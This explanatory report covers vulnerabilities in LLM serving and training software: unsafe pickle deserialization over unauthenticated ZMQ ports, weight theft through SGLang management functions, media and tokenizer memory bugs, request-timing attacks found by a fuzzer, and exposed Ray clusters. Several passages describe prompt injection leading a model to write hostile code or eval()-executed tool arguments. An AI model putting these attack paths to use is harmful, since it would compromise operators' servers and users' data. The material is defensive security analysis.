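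A model with 405 billion parameters is too big for any one GPU and for most single machines, so operators spread it across several. In tensor parallelism, every GPU holds a slice of each layer, and the GPUs combine their partial results before they start the next layer. In pipeline parallelism, each GPU holds a few whole layers and passes its results on. Some operators also use one group of machines to process prompts and send the resulting KV cache to another group, which generates the answers.

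Most of this traffic consists of arrays of numbers. The rest is short control messages, such as a list of the requests to run next or the size of the next array. In vLLM's older V0 engine, a feature called PyNcclPipe moved KV cache between machines. It sent the arrays from GPU to GPU and handled the control messages in ordinary Python code, according to OSV's *vLLM Allows Remote Code Execution via PyNcclPipe Communication Service* (2026).

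A control message starts as a Python object, and pickle is as convenient for sending objects as for saving them. The Python package for the ZMQ messaging library has a function, `recv_pyobj`, that receives a message and unpickles it in one step.

Developers also left out authentication, which checks who sent a message. They expected the sender to be another part of the same program on a private network. PyTorch's developers also left it out of the features that engines use to coordinate their GPUs, for performance reasons, according to vLLM's guidance for operators. These connections are unencrypted, and PyTorch accepts them from anywhere.

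A pickle can call functions as it loads, so anyone who can send one to such a process can run code there with the engine's permissions. Who can send one depends on which network interfaces the process listens on. A computer has an interface for each network it belongs to, such as the internet or a private cluster network, and an internal interface, localhost, that only programs on the same machine can use. A program can listen on one of these interfaces or on all of them.

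### ShadowMQ

In 2024, researchers at Oligo Security noticed that Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications on its Llama models, used `recv_pyobj` on an unauthenticated network connection. Meta replaced pickle with JSON that October. Oligo then searched other inference software and found nearly identical code in five more projects. *ShadowMQ* (Lumelsky, 2025) names the pattern and explains how it spread.

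| Project | What the attacker must reach | What the developers did |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack, from Meta (CVE-2024-50050) | Its ZMQ port | Replaced pickle with JSON |
| vLLM's V0 engine (CVE-2025-30165) | The deployment's primary machine, or the traffic between its machines | Left V0 unfixed and made the unaffected V1 engine the default |
| TensorRT-LLM, from NVIDIA (CVE-2025-23254) | Its ZMQ port | Added a check on each message's sender |
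| Max Server, from Modular (CVE-2025-60455) | Its ZMQ port | Replaced pickle with MessagePack, a compact data format |
| Sarathi-Serve, a Microsoft research project | Its ZMQ port | Nothing by November 2025 |
| SGLang | Its ZMQ port | Incomplete fixes by November 2025 |

Some of the projects had copied the flaw from each other. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's developers borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. Open-source AI projects compete on speed and often borrow each other's designs, and the documentation for functions such as `recv_pyobj` rarely warns about the danger, so Lumelsky doesn't blame carelessness. A fix to the original file doesn't reach the copies, so each project has to learn about the problem and repair it separately.

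Copying may not explain every case. The Hacker News, a security news site, describes Meta's flaw as the root cause, but Lumelsky's evidence of copying concerns vLLM, SGLang and Modular. It doesn't show that any of them took the code from Llama Stack, or that NVIDIA copied from anyone. Several teams could easily make the same mistake when a one-line function does exactly what they need, a pattern Dong and colleagues found across AI projects.

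The vLLM flaw was also harder to exploit than the shared name suggests. When an operator spread the V0 engine over several machines, the secondary machines connected to a primary one and unpickled what it sent. OSV's *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in vLLM Multi-Node Cluster Configuration* (2026) explains that an attacker had to take over the primary machine or redirect traffic on the local network before attacking the secondary ones. The flaw mainly helped an intruder who already controlled one machine to take over the rest.

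The vLLM maintainers wrote that they had decided not to fix this flaw because the V0 engine had been off by default since version 0.8.0 and a repair would have required invasive changes. Lumelsky counts the flaw as fixed because vLLM had a new default engine, but anyone who turned V0 back on remained vulnerable until version 0.10.0, the first that OSV lists as unaffected.

Fixes that use JSON or ordinary MessagePack work because these formats can't call functions, so the server no longer runs a stranger's message as a program. NVIDIA's fix uses HMAC, in which the sender computes a code from the message and a secret key, and the receiver rejects any message whose code doesn't match. This keeps out strangers without the key, but an intruder on a machine that has the key can still produce valid codes.

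Oligo found thousands of ZMQ connections open to the public internet. Some clearly belonged to working inference servers, so some operators are failing to keep internal connections private. Many other kinds of software also use ZMQ, and the program behind an open connection may not use pickle.

### The same mistake in SGLang

In 2026, researchers reported four more flaws of this kind in SGLang, each in a different component. Each flaw let an attacker run code without logging in, but only if the operator had turned on the affected component.

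| Flaw | Component | What the attacker must reach | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-3059 | Message broker for image and video generation | The broker's port, which was open on every interface | Fixed in version 0.5.10 |
| CVE-2026-3060 | Link to a separate encoder for images and other media | The link's port, which was open on every interface | Fixed in version 0.5.10 |
| CVE-2026-7301 | Scheduler for image and video generation | The scheduler's port, if the operator had opened it to other machines | No patch as of 18 May |
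| CVE-2026-14890 | Backup system for models split into "experts" | The system's port, which was open to other machines | No patch as of 16 July |

Orca Security, whose researcher found the first two vulnerabilities, gives both a severity score of 9.8 but notes that a standard text-only SGLang server runs neither component. SGLang had a setting for the broker's address, but the code ignored it, so setting it to localhost did not change where the broker listened.

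Orca Security reported the flaws on 4 February and got no reply. CERT/CC contacted the maintainers directly, again without success, and then wrote a patch itself. The patch made the broker listen only on localhost, which would have stopped remote attacks. It also replaced pickle with MessagePack, but the program would still have passed any message it couldn't read as MessagePack to the pickle loader. Orca Security accepts the patch as a temporary measure only because it restricts the broker to localhost. Its researcher counted more than 20 places in SGLang's code that unpickle data.

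Orca Security published its account in March, before a fix was available. By 7 April, CERT/CC had updated its advisory to say that version 0.5.10 fixed both flaws.

Sources disagree about which interfaces the SGLang scheduler affected by CVE-2026-7301 listens on by default. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) says it listens on every interface. Antiproof, whose researchers found the flaw, writes that the code defaults to localhost, but that every serving example in SGLang's official installation guide changes this to every interface. Antiproof's account is more specific and also explains CERT/CC's description, since an operator who followed the guide would have opened the scheduler to other machines without meaning to.

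SGLang's developers have said little publicly about these reports, but one reviewer of the fix for the first two flaws wrote on GitHub that he or she thought they were less severe than the CVE entries made them appear, because inference servers usually run on a guarded network in a data center. That is a fair criticism of the scores, since a 9.8 assumes that the attacker can already reach the port. The reviewer still supported the fix and agreed that it added negligible delay, which weakens the case for leaving such messages unprotected for the sake of speed.

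The maintainers have also started to replace pickle throughout SGLang. But CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) reports that the setting that controls pickle for internal messages was still on by default in mid-July.

Other engines had the same problem. In KTransformers, the scheduler unpickled messages from anyone who could reach its port, which was open on every network interface. OSV's *KTransformers Unsafe Deserialization RCE via balance_serve* (2026) recorded this in April for versions up to 0.5.3, and OSV's *ktransformers Unauthenticated Pickle Deserialization RCE via ZMQ* (2026) recorded a very similar flaw in July for versions up to 0.6.3. LMDeploy checked that each message was of the expected type, but VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* points out that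 it did so only after unpickling the message, when an attacker's code would already have run. To exploit the flaw, an attacker had to be able to choose which machine LMDeploy received its messages from.

### LMCache

LMCache stores KV cache outside the engine so that several vLLM workers can share it. In its multiprocess mode, it runs as a separate server that the workers contact through ZMQ. The developers already used MessagePack, a safe format, for these messages, but they had added a special data type that contained a pickle. The server unpickled it while reading the message, before checking what kind of message it was.

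The security company JFrog disclosed the flaw, CVE-2026-105192, on 7 October 2026. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reported that it affected every version from 0.3.9, released a year earlier, to 0.5.5, and that no fix was available that day. An attacker had to reach the cache server's port, but the server listened only on localhost by default, and a copy of LMCache running inside a single vLLM process didn't open the port.

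As with SGLang, the official examples were less safe than the default. LMCache's example for Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines, made the server listen on every network interface. The official container images also ran LMCache as root, so an attacker who reached a server set up this way would have had full administrative rights inside the container.

LMCache's developers had fixed the flaw in version 0.5.6 by 16 October. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) reports that they replaced pickle with a format that allows only a fixed list of data types, changed the examples to use localhost, and stopped running the containers as root. Operators who share a cache between machines still have to open the port to those machines, so the new format probably matters most to them.

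### The same exposure in C++

llama.cpp's optional RPC server (short for "remote procedure call") lets one copy of the program use the processors of other machines. Like the engines above, it has no authentication. Unlike them, it doesn't use pickle. Clients send it descriptions of arrays and of the operations to perform on them, and C++ code carries these out.

The security company VulnCheck disclosed CVE-2026-137567, a flaw in this server, on 26 November 2026. Faisal (2026) explains in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* that when a client asks the server to copy one array onto another, the server should first check that the destination lies inside the memory it has set aside. It skipped this check when the destination array had no elements, so an attacker could make it write outside that memory.

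ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) notes that clients can ask the server where its blocks of memory begin, which makes address randomization a much weaker defence than usual. This made the flaw more useful to an attacker than most C++ errors, though exploiting it would still take more work than sending a pickle.

To use the flaw, an attacker had to reach the RPC server's port on a machine running a build from b11450 to b12657. People who ran llama.cpp on a single machine and never started the RPC server were not affected. The developers released the fix, build b12658, two days before the disclosure. As of late November, there were no reports of attacks.

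Two earlier flaws in the same server resembled this one, and an attacker needed only a connection to the port to exploit either. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-34159* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reports that the server skipped all its bounds checks when a different field was zero, which the developers fixed in build b8492. Lutra Security's *llama.cpp Use-After-Free in RPC GRAPH_RECOMPUTE Handler* (2026) reports that the server kept using memory after releasing it, a flaw fixed in build b8585.

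A Python project can prevent the pickle attacks by changing its message format, although it may have to do so in many places. llama.cpp's developers have no equivalent fix, so they have to either get every check on every operation right or keep strangers away from the port. In their documentation, they call the RPC server a "fragile and insecure" proof of concept and tell operators never to run it on an open network.

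### Stealing the weights without running any code

Engines also have management functions, which operators use to pause the server, load an adapter or replace the weights. These functions often share a web server with ordinary requests, so anyone who can send the model a question may be able to reach them too.

On 30 July 2026, CERT/CC published six flaws in SGLang, several of them in management functions. One, CVE-2026-15978, lets an attacker steal a model without running any code on the server. SGLang has two functions that together broadcast the model's weights to other machines, using NVIDIA's library for moving data between GPUs. If the operator hasn't set any API keys (passwords for programs), anyone who can reach SGLang's web interface can call both functions and receive the weights.

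Reinforcement-learning runs legitimately need such transfers, but strangers should not have been able to start one. The theft needs no new program on the server, so a defender who watches for unexpected processes would miss it. The most visible sign would be the volume of outgoing traffic. A firewall that blocks unknown outgoing connections could stop the transfer.

The other flaws in management functions mostly repeat earlier mistakes:

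- CVE-2026-15969 lets an attacker run code through a function for loading adapters. SGLang's developers had protected the function with a list of forbidden pickle functions, but the list was incomplete.
- CVE-2026-15976 is in a function that replaces the model's weights. It can fall back on loading a pickle file with PyTorch's `weights_only` protection off, so the attacker also needs a malicious model repository for it to load.
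- CVE-2026-15977 affects operators who set only an administrator key. SGLang's information page then reveals API keys to people who shouldn't have them.

The attacker must be able to reach the web interface in each case. SGLang's maintainers had not released patches when CERT/CC published the advisory, and CERT/CC had tried to coordinate with them without success.

vLLM's API key also protects less than an operator might expect. According to vLLM's guidance, the key covers only web addresses that begin with certain prefixes. Someone without the key can still use several other addresses on the same server to query the model, pause it, cancel other people's requests or, on some servers, update the weights. vLLM's developers advise operators not to rely on the key alone. They recommend a reverse proxy, a separate server in front of vLLM that passes on only the kinds of request the operator has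 approved.

### How far a private network protects the engine

vLLM's developers don't claim that its internal connections are secure. Their guidance calls all communication between machines "insecure by default" and makes the operator responsible for placing those machines on an isolated network. PyTorch's developers take the same position, and it has some merit. Encrypting and checking huge arrays as they move between GPUs could slow the model down. That argument is much weaker for control messages, which are small, and pickle attacks arrive in control messages.

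The larger problem is that an operator can follow this advice and still end up with an open port. PyNcclPipe had a setting, `--kv-ip`, for the private address that its machines should use. vLLM passed this address to PyTorch, but PyTorch used it only for outgoing connections and listened for incoming ones on every interface. If the server was also connected to the internet, anyone who could reach the port from there could send a pickle and run code.

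OSV gives this flaw a score of 9.8. It affected only servers that used PyNcclPipe with the V0 engine, in vLLM versions 0.6.5 to 0.8.4. Three parties reported it independently. PyTorch's developers responded to a private report about the behaviour by saying it was intentional. vLLM's developers therefore wrote a workaround that forces PyTorch to listen only on the chosen address.

Corgea's *vLLM Allows Remote Code Execution via Mooncake Integration* explains that when vLLM was used with Mooncake, another system for moving KV cache between machines, the connections were open on every interface, and operators had no setting to restrict them to a private network. Anyone who could reach the connections could run code. OSV's *vLLM Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Mooncake Integration* (2025) then reported a similar flaw in the same integration, where a call to `recv_pyobj` hid another use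 of pickle. vLLM's developers fixed it in version 0.8.5.

A firewall, or a network with no route to the outside, would have blocked outsiders in all these cases, because neither depends on the engine's settings. vLLM's developers now recommend blocking every incoming connection except those to the API server, and allowing only trusted machines to reach the internal ports. They warn that PyTorch may open a port on every interface even when vLLM runs on a single machine, so this advice also applies to operators without a cluster.

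A firewall at the edge of the network doesn't stop an attacker who is already inside. Such an attacker can also read traffic between machines unless the operator encrypts it. Attackers can sometimes get inside without breaking into a machine. For example, vLLM has an optional demonstration tool that runs Python code written by the model in a container. By default, the container has no network isolation of its own, so it may be able to reach the engine's internal ports. If an attacker used prompt injection to make the model write hostile code, that code would connect from inside the private network.

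## Can the text or media passing through a server exploit it?

A firewall can hide an engine's internal ports, but the operator has to leave the API server open to users. Their requests go through a lot of ordinary code, including media decoders and the tokenizer, before they reach the model. Researchers have found serious flaws in this code in vLLM, llama.cpp and SGLang. Most of these flaws affect only servers that use a particular feature.

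| Flaw | Input that triggers it | Which installations it affects | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-62164 | An array of numbers sent in place of text | vLLM 0.10.2 and 0.11.0, and later versions if the operator turned the feature on | Off by default from 0.11.1, missing check added in 0.13.0 |
| CVE-2026-22778 | A link to a video | vLLM 0.8.3 to 0.14.0, with a model that accepts video | 0.14.1 |
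| CVE-2025-52566 | More than two billion tokens of text | llama.cpp before build b5721 | b5721 |
| CVE-2026-7304 | A Python function | SGLang from 0.4.1.post7, if the operator turned the feature on | No fixed version listed |
| CVE-2026-7302 | The name of an uploaded file | SGLang from 0.5.5, when it generates images or video | No patch as of 18 May 2026 |

### Numbers in place of text

A model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. The engine normally looks up these embeddings after tokenizing the prompt. vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs* describes a feature that lets clients send embeddings directly, including ones that match no token in the model's vocabulary.

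OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2018* describes how embeddings pass from a client to the API server. The client saves the embeddings as a PyTorch array, encodes the bytes, and sends them in a web request. The server decodes the bytes, opens them with `torch.load`, checks that the result is an array with an accepted number format, and converts it to an ordinary full array.

The flaw arose when PyTorch converted sparse arrays to full ones. A sparse array represents an array of mostly zeros by listing only the nonzero values and their positions. To convert it, PyTorch sets aside memory for the full array and writes each listed value at its position. If an array with four places lists a value for place nine, PyTorch writes that value outside the memory it set aside. PyTorch can check the positions first, but it leaves this check off by default for speed, and vLLM had not turned it on.

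vLLM did open the array with `weights_only` turned on, but the attack needed only an array with false positions, which the restricted loader permits. The write could crash the server and might have allowed code execution.

vLLM's developers needed three attempts to fix the vulnerability. Version 0.11.1 only turned the feature off by default, so that vLLM rejected embeddings unless the operator had allowed them. This protected most operators, but OSV's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026) notes that anyone who turned the feature back on was still vulnerable. Version 0.13.0 added the missing check by having PyTorch check the positions in any embeddings vLLM accepted.

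In August 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-73557* (2026) reported a way around the check. PyTorch turns the check on or off for the whole process, but vLLM can load several embeddings from one chat request at the same time. For each embedding, vLLM saved the current setting, turned the check on, and restored the saved setting after loading. It could therefore turn the check off after loading one embedding while it was still loading another. vLLM 0.26.0 fixed this.

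The original flaw has a severity score of 8.8. The later one has a score of 6.3, which assumes at most a limited effect on the server's availability. vLLM's documentation still warns that embeddings of the wrong shape may crash the engine, and tells operators to turn the feature on only for trusted users.

### Video

When a client sends vLLM a link to a video, vLLM downloads the file and gives it to OpenCV, the computer-vision library in which both 2017 studies found bugs. OpenCV uses a bundled copy of FFmpeg, a widely used media library. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026) reports a flaw in the code that decodes JPEG 2000, an image format that some videos use for their frames.

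The decoder stores a picture's brightness and colour in separate layers. A colour layer can have half the height and width of the brightness layer, so it needs a quarter of the memory. The decoder didn't check whether the data would fit, so it could write a full-size layer into the space for a quarter-size one.

Address randomization would normally have made it hard to use this flaw for more than a crash, but a second flaw, in vLLM itself, largely removed that defence. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*, vLLM responded to invalid images with an error message containing a memory address, which cut the number of guesses an attacker needed from about 4 billion to about 8. An attacker who combined the two flaws could execute code.

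GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) gives the combination a score of 9.8. A default vLLM installation doesn't require clients to log in, and setting an API key didn't prevent the attack, which could go through a web address the key didn't cover. The operator didn't have to load or open anything, as the victim of a malicious model file does. But the flaw affected only servers running a model that accepts video, so most text-only servers were safe.

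Fixing vLLM alone doesn't remove the faulty decoder from other software. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* lists the decoder flaw under its own identifier, CVE-2025-9951. An operator who checks only vLLM's advisories could miss the next similar flaw until someone connects it to vLLM. Red Hat rated the combination "Critical" and had no workaround that met its standards for ease of use and stability.

### Very long text

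Plain text gives an attacker much less opportunity to exploit a server. The tokenizer in llama.cpp had a memory-corruption flaw, which OSV's *CVE-2025-52566* (2025) gives a severity score of 8.6, but triggering it took an enormous amount of text.

After llama.cpp applies the chat template, its tokenizer converts the text to tokens and copies them into an array. Before copying them, the program compares the number of tokens with the space available. According to the advisory on GitHub, it converted the number of tokens to a signed 32-bit integer, which can be at most 2,147,483,647. With one more token, the number wrapped around to −2,147,483,648. A negative number is smaller than any amount of space, so the check passed and the program copied billions of tokens into memory it hadn't set aside.

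Even if every character became a separate token, the text would take up more than two gigabytes. The advisory warns that any text input could be an entry point, but its own test ran into several obstacles. llama.cpp's older template code rejected such a large message, so the researcher had to use the newer code for Jinja templates. With the most common type of tokenizer, a different bug kept the test from reaching this one. The test also used a command-line program rather than llama.cpp's server, and OSV scores the flaw as a local attack that requires user action.

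The severity score therefore probably overstates how useful the flaw was to an attacker. A server that limits requests to a few megabytes would reject the text before it reached the tokenizer. The developers' fix, llama.cpp's *vocab : prevent tokenizer overflow (#14301)*, returns an error when there are too many tokens to count.

This fits Chromium's rule, which requires a sandbox for complex media but not for text that the software only tokenizes. A short video file can contain many unusual combinations of settings that a decoder might mishandle, while a tokenizer processes all text in much the same way.

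### Functions and file names

At each step, a model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. SGLang is designed to let a client send a Python function that changes these scores before the engine picks a token, for example to rule out certain words. This lets the client customise the output without asking the operator to change the server.

Antiproof, which found the flaw, explains that the function arrives as bytes saved with dill, a Python package that extends pickle. The server passed these bytes to dill's loader without checking them or requiring the client to log in, so anyone who could send a request to such a server could run code on it. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-7304* adds that the attacker's code runs before the engine picks its first token, so an error message in reply doesn't mean the attack failed.

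The feature is off by default, which would normally limit the damage, but SGLang's documentation recommends turning it on for DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4, two popular models. An operator who followed that advice could therefore open the server to attack, as with the installation guide that exposed SGLang's scheduler.

Sources disagree about which servers are vulnerable. CERT/CC writes that the operator must have turned on SGLang's mode for generating images and video. Antiproof writes only that the setting for custom functions must be on and the server must be reachable. Antiproof is probably right, since SGLang's documentation recommends that setting for DeepSeek-R1, which handles only text.

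When CERT/CC published its advisory on 18 May 2026, SGLang's maintainers had neither replied to it nor released a patch. Kodem's *CVE-2026-7304* lists every version up to 0.5.12 as affected and gives no fixed version. A safer design would let clients choose only from functions the operator had installed. Changing the message format, as other projects did for their internal connections, wouldn't be enough, because the feature's purpose is to run the client's function.

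Antiproof also found that SGLang didn't check whether the name of an uploaded file pointed to a different folder. When a client uploads a picture or video for editing, the server saves it under a name that includes the client's file name. An attacker could therefore write a file anywhere the server's process had permission to write, even if the file's contents were harmless. Antiproof gives this flaw a score of 9.1.

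### Valid requests that do harm together

All these attacks need a request with something wrong in it, but Zhao and colleagues looked for failures that occur when several valid requests arrive at about the same time. They assume an attacker who is an ordinary client, uses only the documented interface, and cannot access the server's code or private data.

GRIEF, a fuzzer presented in May 2026, works on whole schedules of requests. A schedule records when each request arrives, how long it is, and whether the client cancels it or disconnects. GRIEF changes the timing, adds and removes events, and joins parts of different schedules. It monitors response times, resource use and the KV cache, and keeps the schedules that cause unusual behaviour. Sometimes it fills the cache with one schedule and then sends a burst of requests from another, because an engine under heavy load is more likely to reuse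 old cache blocks incorrectly.

The researchers ran GRIEF for eight hours each on vLLM and SGLang. They used a version of Qwen2.5 with only half a billion parameters so they could test many schedules quickly. They reported 15 flaws, although their table contains 13. Developers had confirmed 10.

| Failure | Found in vLLM | Found in SGLang | Confirmed by developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request changes the answer to another | 5 | 2 | 7 |
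| One request severely slows down others | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The server crashes or hangs | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The clearest result is a slowdown in vLLM. Eight clients sent ordinary requests and waited a median of 12.1 milliseconds for the first token. A ninth client then repeatedly sent a particular kind of valid request, one at a time, for 47 minutes. During that period, only 16 of the other clients' requests received a first token, after a median wait of 18.8 seconds. After those 16, none received anything until the ninth client stopped, when response times returned to normal.

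Zhao and colleagues describe this as a 1,361-fold delay, though the ratio of the two medians is about 1,550. Both figures exclude the worst-affected requests, which never received a first token.

The GPU had spare capacity throughout. The ninth client's requests created extra work for the CPU, and the operating system kept pausing the engine core. Sharing GPU time more fairly wouldn't have helped, because the engine core can't make scheduling decisions while it is paused. The server reported no errors, so an operator who monitored only crashes and error messages would have missed the attack.

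In SGLang, GRIEF found a crash after about two minutes. The schedule of requests that triggered it mixed requests for the base model with requests for two adapters while the KV cache was nearly full. SGLang accepted each request when it arrived alone, but together they made the scheduler's record of active adapters differ from the adapters it had loaded, and an internal check shut the server down. Replaying the schedule crashed a fresh server in about ten seconds. The crash came some time after the requests that caused it, so the logs just before it looked normal.

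These two attacks don't depend on what the model has learned, so they would work even on a model with random weights. The researchers tested only servers they controlled. The attacks might do much less harm to a commercial service that limits each client's requests or gives each customer a separate server.

### Telling a bug from normal variation

Crashes are easy to recognise, but a changed answer may not indicate a problem. Language models often choose tokens partly at random. Even when the operator turns this off, the same prompt can produce different answers, because the engine processes requests in groups, and the size of a group can affect how the GPU rounds its results. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token may then be different too.

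GRIEF therefore replays a suspicious request under controlled conditions, without random choices, and compares the new answer with the original. If the two match, it dismisses the case. Otherwise it finds the first token that differs and calculates

Δ = *L*(replayed token) − *L*(original token),

where *L* is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave each token in the replay. If Δ is below a set limit and the original token was among the model's top candidates, GRIEF treats the difference as normal variation. If not, it reports a bug.

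Suppose the replayed token had a probability of 48% and the original token 47%. With natural logarithms, Δ is about 0.02, so a small rounding difference could explain the change. If the probabilities were 97% and 0.01%, Δ would be about 9.2, and something more than rounding must have affected the original run.

GRIEF can also track the KV cache directly and look for blocks that the engine reused for the wrong request. It reports such reuse only if it recurs in at least two-thirds of repeated runs.

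### Did one user's data change another user's answer?

To see how such a bug could affect users, Zhao and colleagues tested a KV-cache flaw in vLLM, CVE-2026-7141, with the larger model Qwen3-8B. They gave the model school mathematics problems with known answers, and ran each problem ten times alone, ten times alongside a normal request, and ten times alongside a request designed to trigger the flaw.

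One problem asked for the sum of 24, 48 and 15 baby outfits. The model answered 87 every time when the problem ran alone, but 63 every time when it ran alongside the trigger, because the model left out the first 24. The wrong answer was fluent and properly formatted, so only the arithmetic would have shown a user that something was wrong. Running a normal request at the same time did not cause this error.

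Zhao and colleagues attribute the change to old cache data from another request. But the attacker could not choose which wrong answer the victim got. When the researchers replaced the trigger's text with two unrelated texts, the victim's answers were exactly the same as before. The experiment also doesn't show that one user could read another's private text. The paper describes one kind of error as a value copied from another request, but that value, 63, is the sum of 48 and 15, which are both in the victim's own problem.

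Another of the paper's examples is weaker evidence of a wrong answer. The model correctly worked out that the answer was 20, then kept rechecking it until it ran out of space. The grading program took 40, the last number in the unfinished text, as the model's answer.

It is now less clear that the flaw exists. The public record attributes the flaw to memory that vLLM didn't clear before use, but GCVE (2026) has marked it "Disputed" and notes that the proposed patch didn't fix the problem. Tenable's *CVE-2026-7141* quotes a third party who suggests the harmless explanation that vLLM groups requests differently depending on when they arrive.

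The outfit problem somewhat supports this explanation. The right and wrong answers are identical until one has "24 times 2" where the other has "24 multiplied by 2". These phrases are almost interchangeable, so a rounding difference could plausibly have decided between them and changed the rest of the answer. The result with the unrelated texts fits both explanations, since neither depends on the trigger's content.

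The best evidence for a real bug is that a normal request running at the same time left the answers unchanged. That comparison is convincing only if vLLM grouped its work the same way for the normal request and the trigger. GRIEF's probability test is also meant to rule out near-ties. On balance, Zhao and colleagues have shown that a well-timed request can change another user's answer, but the cause remains uncertain. The failed patch suggests that the public record's diagnosis is wrong or incomplete. The dispute doesn't affect Zhao and colleagues' findings about slowdowns and crashes.

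### When the model writes the attack

An engine also handles the text that the model produces, which a client can influence through the prompt. This text can lead to code execution, as in CVE-2025-9141, the `eval()` flaw in vLLM's parser for Qwen3-Coder.

The parser converts each tool argument from text to the type the tool expects, so the characters "42" become the number 42. *CVE-2025-9141*, an analysis by the security company Miggo, explains that the parser tried the standard types and then JSON. If neither worked, it used `eval()`, perhaps because that function can also turn the text of a list into an actual list.

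An attacker therefore had to get the model to write code into an argument that reached this last step. According to OSV, the attack required automatic tool calling, this parser and an argument of an unrecognised type. Wiz reports that vLLM's developers added the parser in July 2025. They fixed the flaw in version 0.10.1.1 on 20 August, the day it became public.

The flaw's severity score and Red Hat's rating are both based on an attacker who has to log in, but vLLM doesn't require a login by default. If the scorers had assumed no login, as they did for the video flaw, this flaw would also have received 9.8, because they otherwise rated the two flaws identically. Anyone who could reach a server that had no API key and met the three conditions could have tried the attack.

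The attacker might not have needed to contact the server. If a user asked the model to summarise a web page, instructions on that page could in principle have led the model to write the dangerous argument.

By the two-part test, this is a mixed attack. It depends on the model as well as the parser, so it is less reliable than sending a malicious function to SGLang. The model might refuse or change the code enough to break it.

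The danger extends beyond one parser. Radway and colleagues showed in September 2026 that a model's output can be the first step in compromising the machine that runs the model.

Developers can apply the same checks to a model's output as to a request from a stranger. A parser that doesn't recognise an argument's type can reject the argument or leave it as text. Forcing the model to use a strict format such as JSON isn't enough, because valid JSON can still contain text that is dangerous to run as code. The application that receives the tool call needs its own checks, since an argument that is harmless to vLLM's parser may be dangerous in a database query or a system command.

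## Is the software used for training exposed in the same way?

A training cluster doesn't normally answer requests from the public, so an attacker usually can't reach it by sending a long prompt or a link to a video. But training software has many of the same weak points as an inference server, because it also uses PyTorch, opens checkpoints and passes messages between machines. The way people train models makes several of these weak points worse.

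A large training run can last for weeks on thousands of GPUs. Some machines will fail, so the software regularly saves a checkpoint and reloads the latest one after a failure, often unattended. Teams share the machines through a scheduler, which accepts code from its users and runs it wherever there is room. Researchers often install new packages to try out ideas. Many also need permission to change the training code, the data and the saved files, and few people would have that much access to a server that handles customers' requests.

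### Checkpoints

A checkpoint for resuming a training run has to hold the step number and the optimizer's state as well as the weights. The optimizer computes how much to change each weight, and Adam, a common one, keeps two running averages for every weight. Most of this data is arrays of numbers, but many training programs also pickle the surrounding Python objects.

NVIDIA's Merlin is a set of tools for recommender systems, which predict, for example, what a shopper will look at next. One of its libraries, Transformers4Rec, adapts the design of language models to this task. Girnus (2025) explains in *CVE-2025-23298* that the library has a function that restores a model from a checkpoint, to resume training or to put the model into use. The function passed the checkpoint to `torch.load` without selecting the restricted loader.

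Girnus tested this with a checkpoint that contained a system command, which ran before the function had loaded any weights. The attacker gained only the rights of the program that opened the file, but that meant full administrative access if the program was running as root. Girnus writes that such services often run with high privileges, which makes this outcome plausible.

The attacker still needed to get the file to the victim, for example through a model-sharing site or a shared storage folder. An automated pipeline would then load it without anyone deciding to open it. NVIDIA published an advisory in August 2025, less than three months after Girnus's team reported the flaw, and changed the library to rebuild only approved types of object. Even the original function should have been much safer on an up-to-date installation because of PyTorch's newer default.

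The same mistake appeared in PyTorch Lightning, a more widely used framework that handles the routine parts of a training run, such as saving and reloading. GitLab's *CVE-2026-31221* (2026) reports that in version 2.6.0 and earlier, Lightning's standard command for loading a checkpoint did not turn on the restricted loader. In July, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3624* (2026) described another way a checkpoint could run code in versions up to 2.6.5, because Lightning imported Python modules named in the checkpoint. Rapid7 lists the unrestricted loading mistake in a small script that shrinks checkpoints, so shrinking a checkpoint can also run an attacker's code.

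### Schedulers

vLLM can use Ray to spread a model over several machines, but many teams also use Ray to run training jobs. Its job interface receives a command over the network and runs it on the cluster. Before version 2.52.0, Ray had no built-in way to check who had sent the command.

In November 2023, researchers published five CVEs for Ray. Anyscale, which develops Ray, soon fixed four but rejected the fifth, CVE-2023-48022, which concerned Ray's lack of authentication. Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) argues that Ray exists to run whatever code its users submit. Anyone who can send a request to Ray's dashboard can already use it to run any program, so a bug that lets them do so gives them no new power. Anyscale therefore places the security boundary outside the cluster and expects the operator to keep untrusted machines from connecting.

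Anyscale also worried that a login check would give users "the facade of security" and lead them to neglect to secure the network around the cluster. Python's developers gave nearly the same reason for removing pickle's safety checks in 2003. But Anyscale accepted that reasonable people could disagree, and promised to add authentication later as an extra layer.

Anyscale is right that a person with legitimate access to a cluster gains nothing from such a bug. But an operator who connects a cluster to the internet by mistake doesn't mean to let strangers run programs on it. A stranger who does so is carrying out an implementation attack under the two-part test, even though Ray works as documented.

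Attackers had found such clusters before the public dispute began. MITRE's *ShadowRay* dates the first campaign from September 2023 to March 2024 and lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the affected sectors. The attackers mined cryptocurrency on the clusters, stole secrets and copied data from running jobs. Oligo Security, which discovered and named the campaign, found that attackers had controlled some machines for at least seven months.

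Oligo said attackers had compromised thousands of Ray servers, while TechTarget's *Unpatched flaw in Anyscale's Ray AI framework under attack* reports that Anyscale had received no reports of exploitation. Both statements may be true, since victims may not have noticed the attacks, and those who did had no obligation to tell Anyscale.

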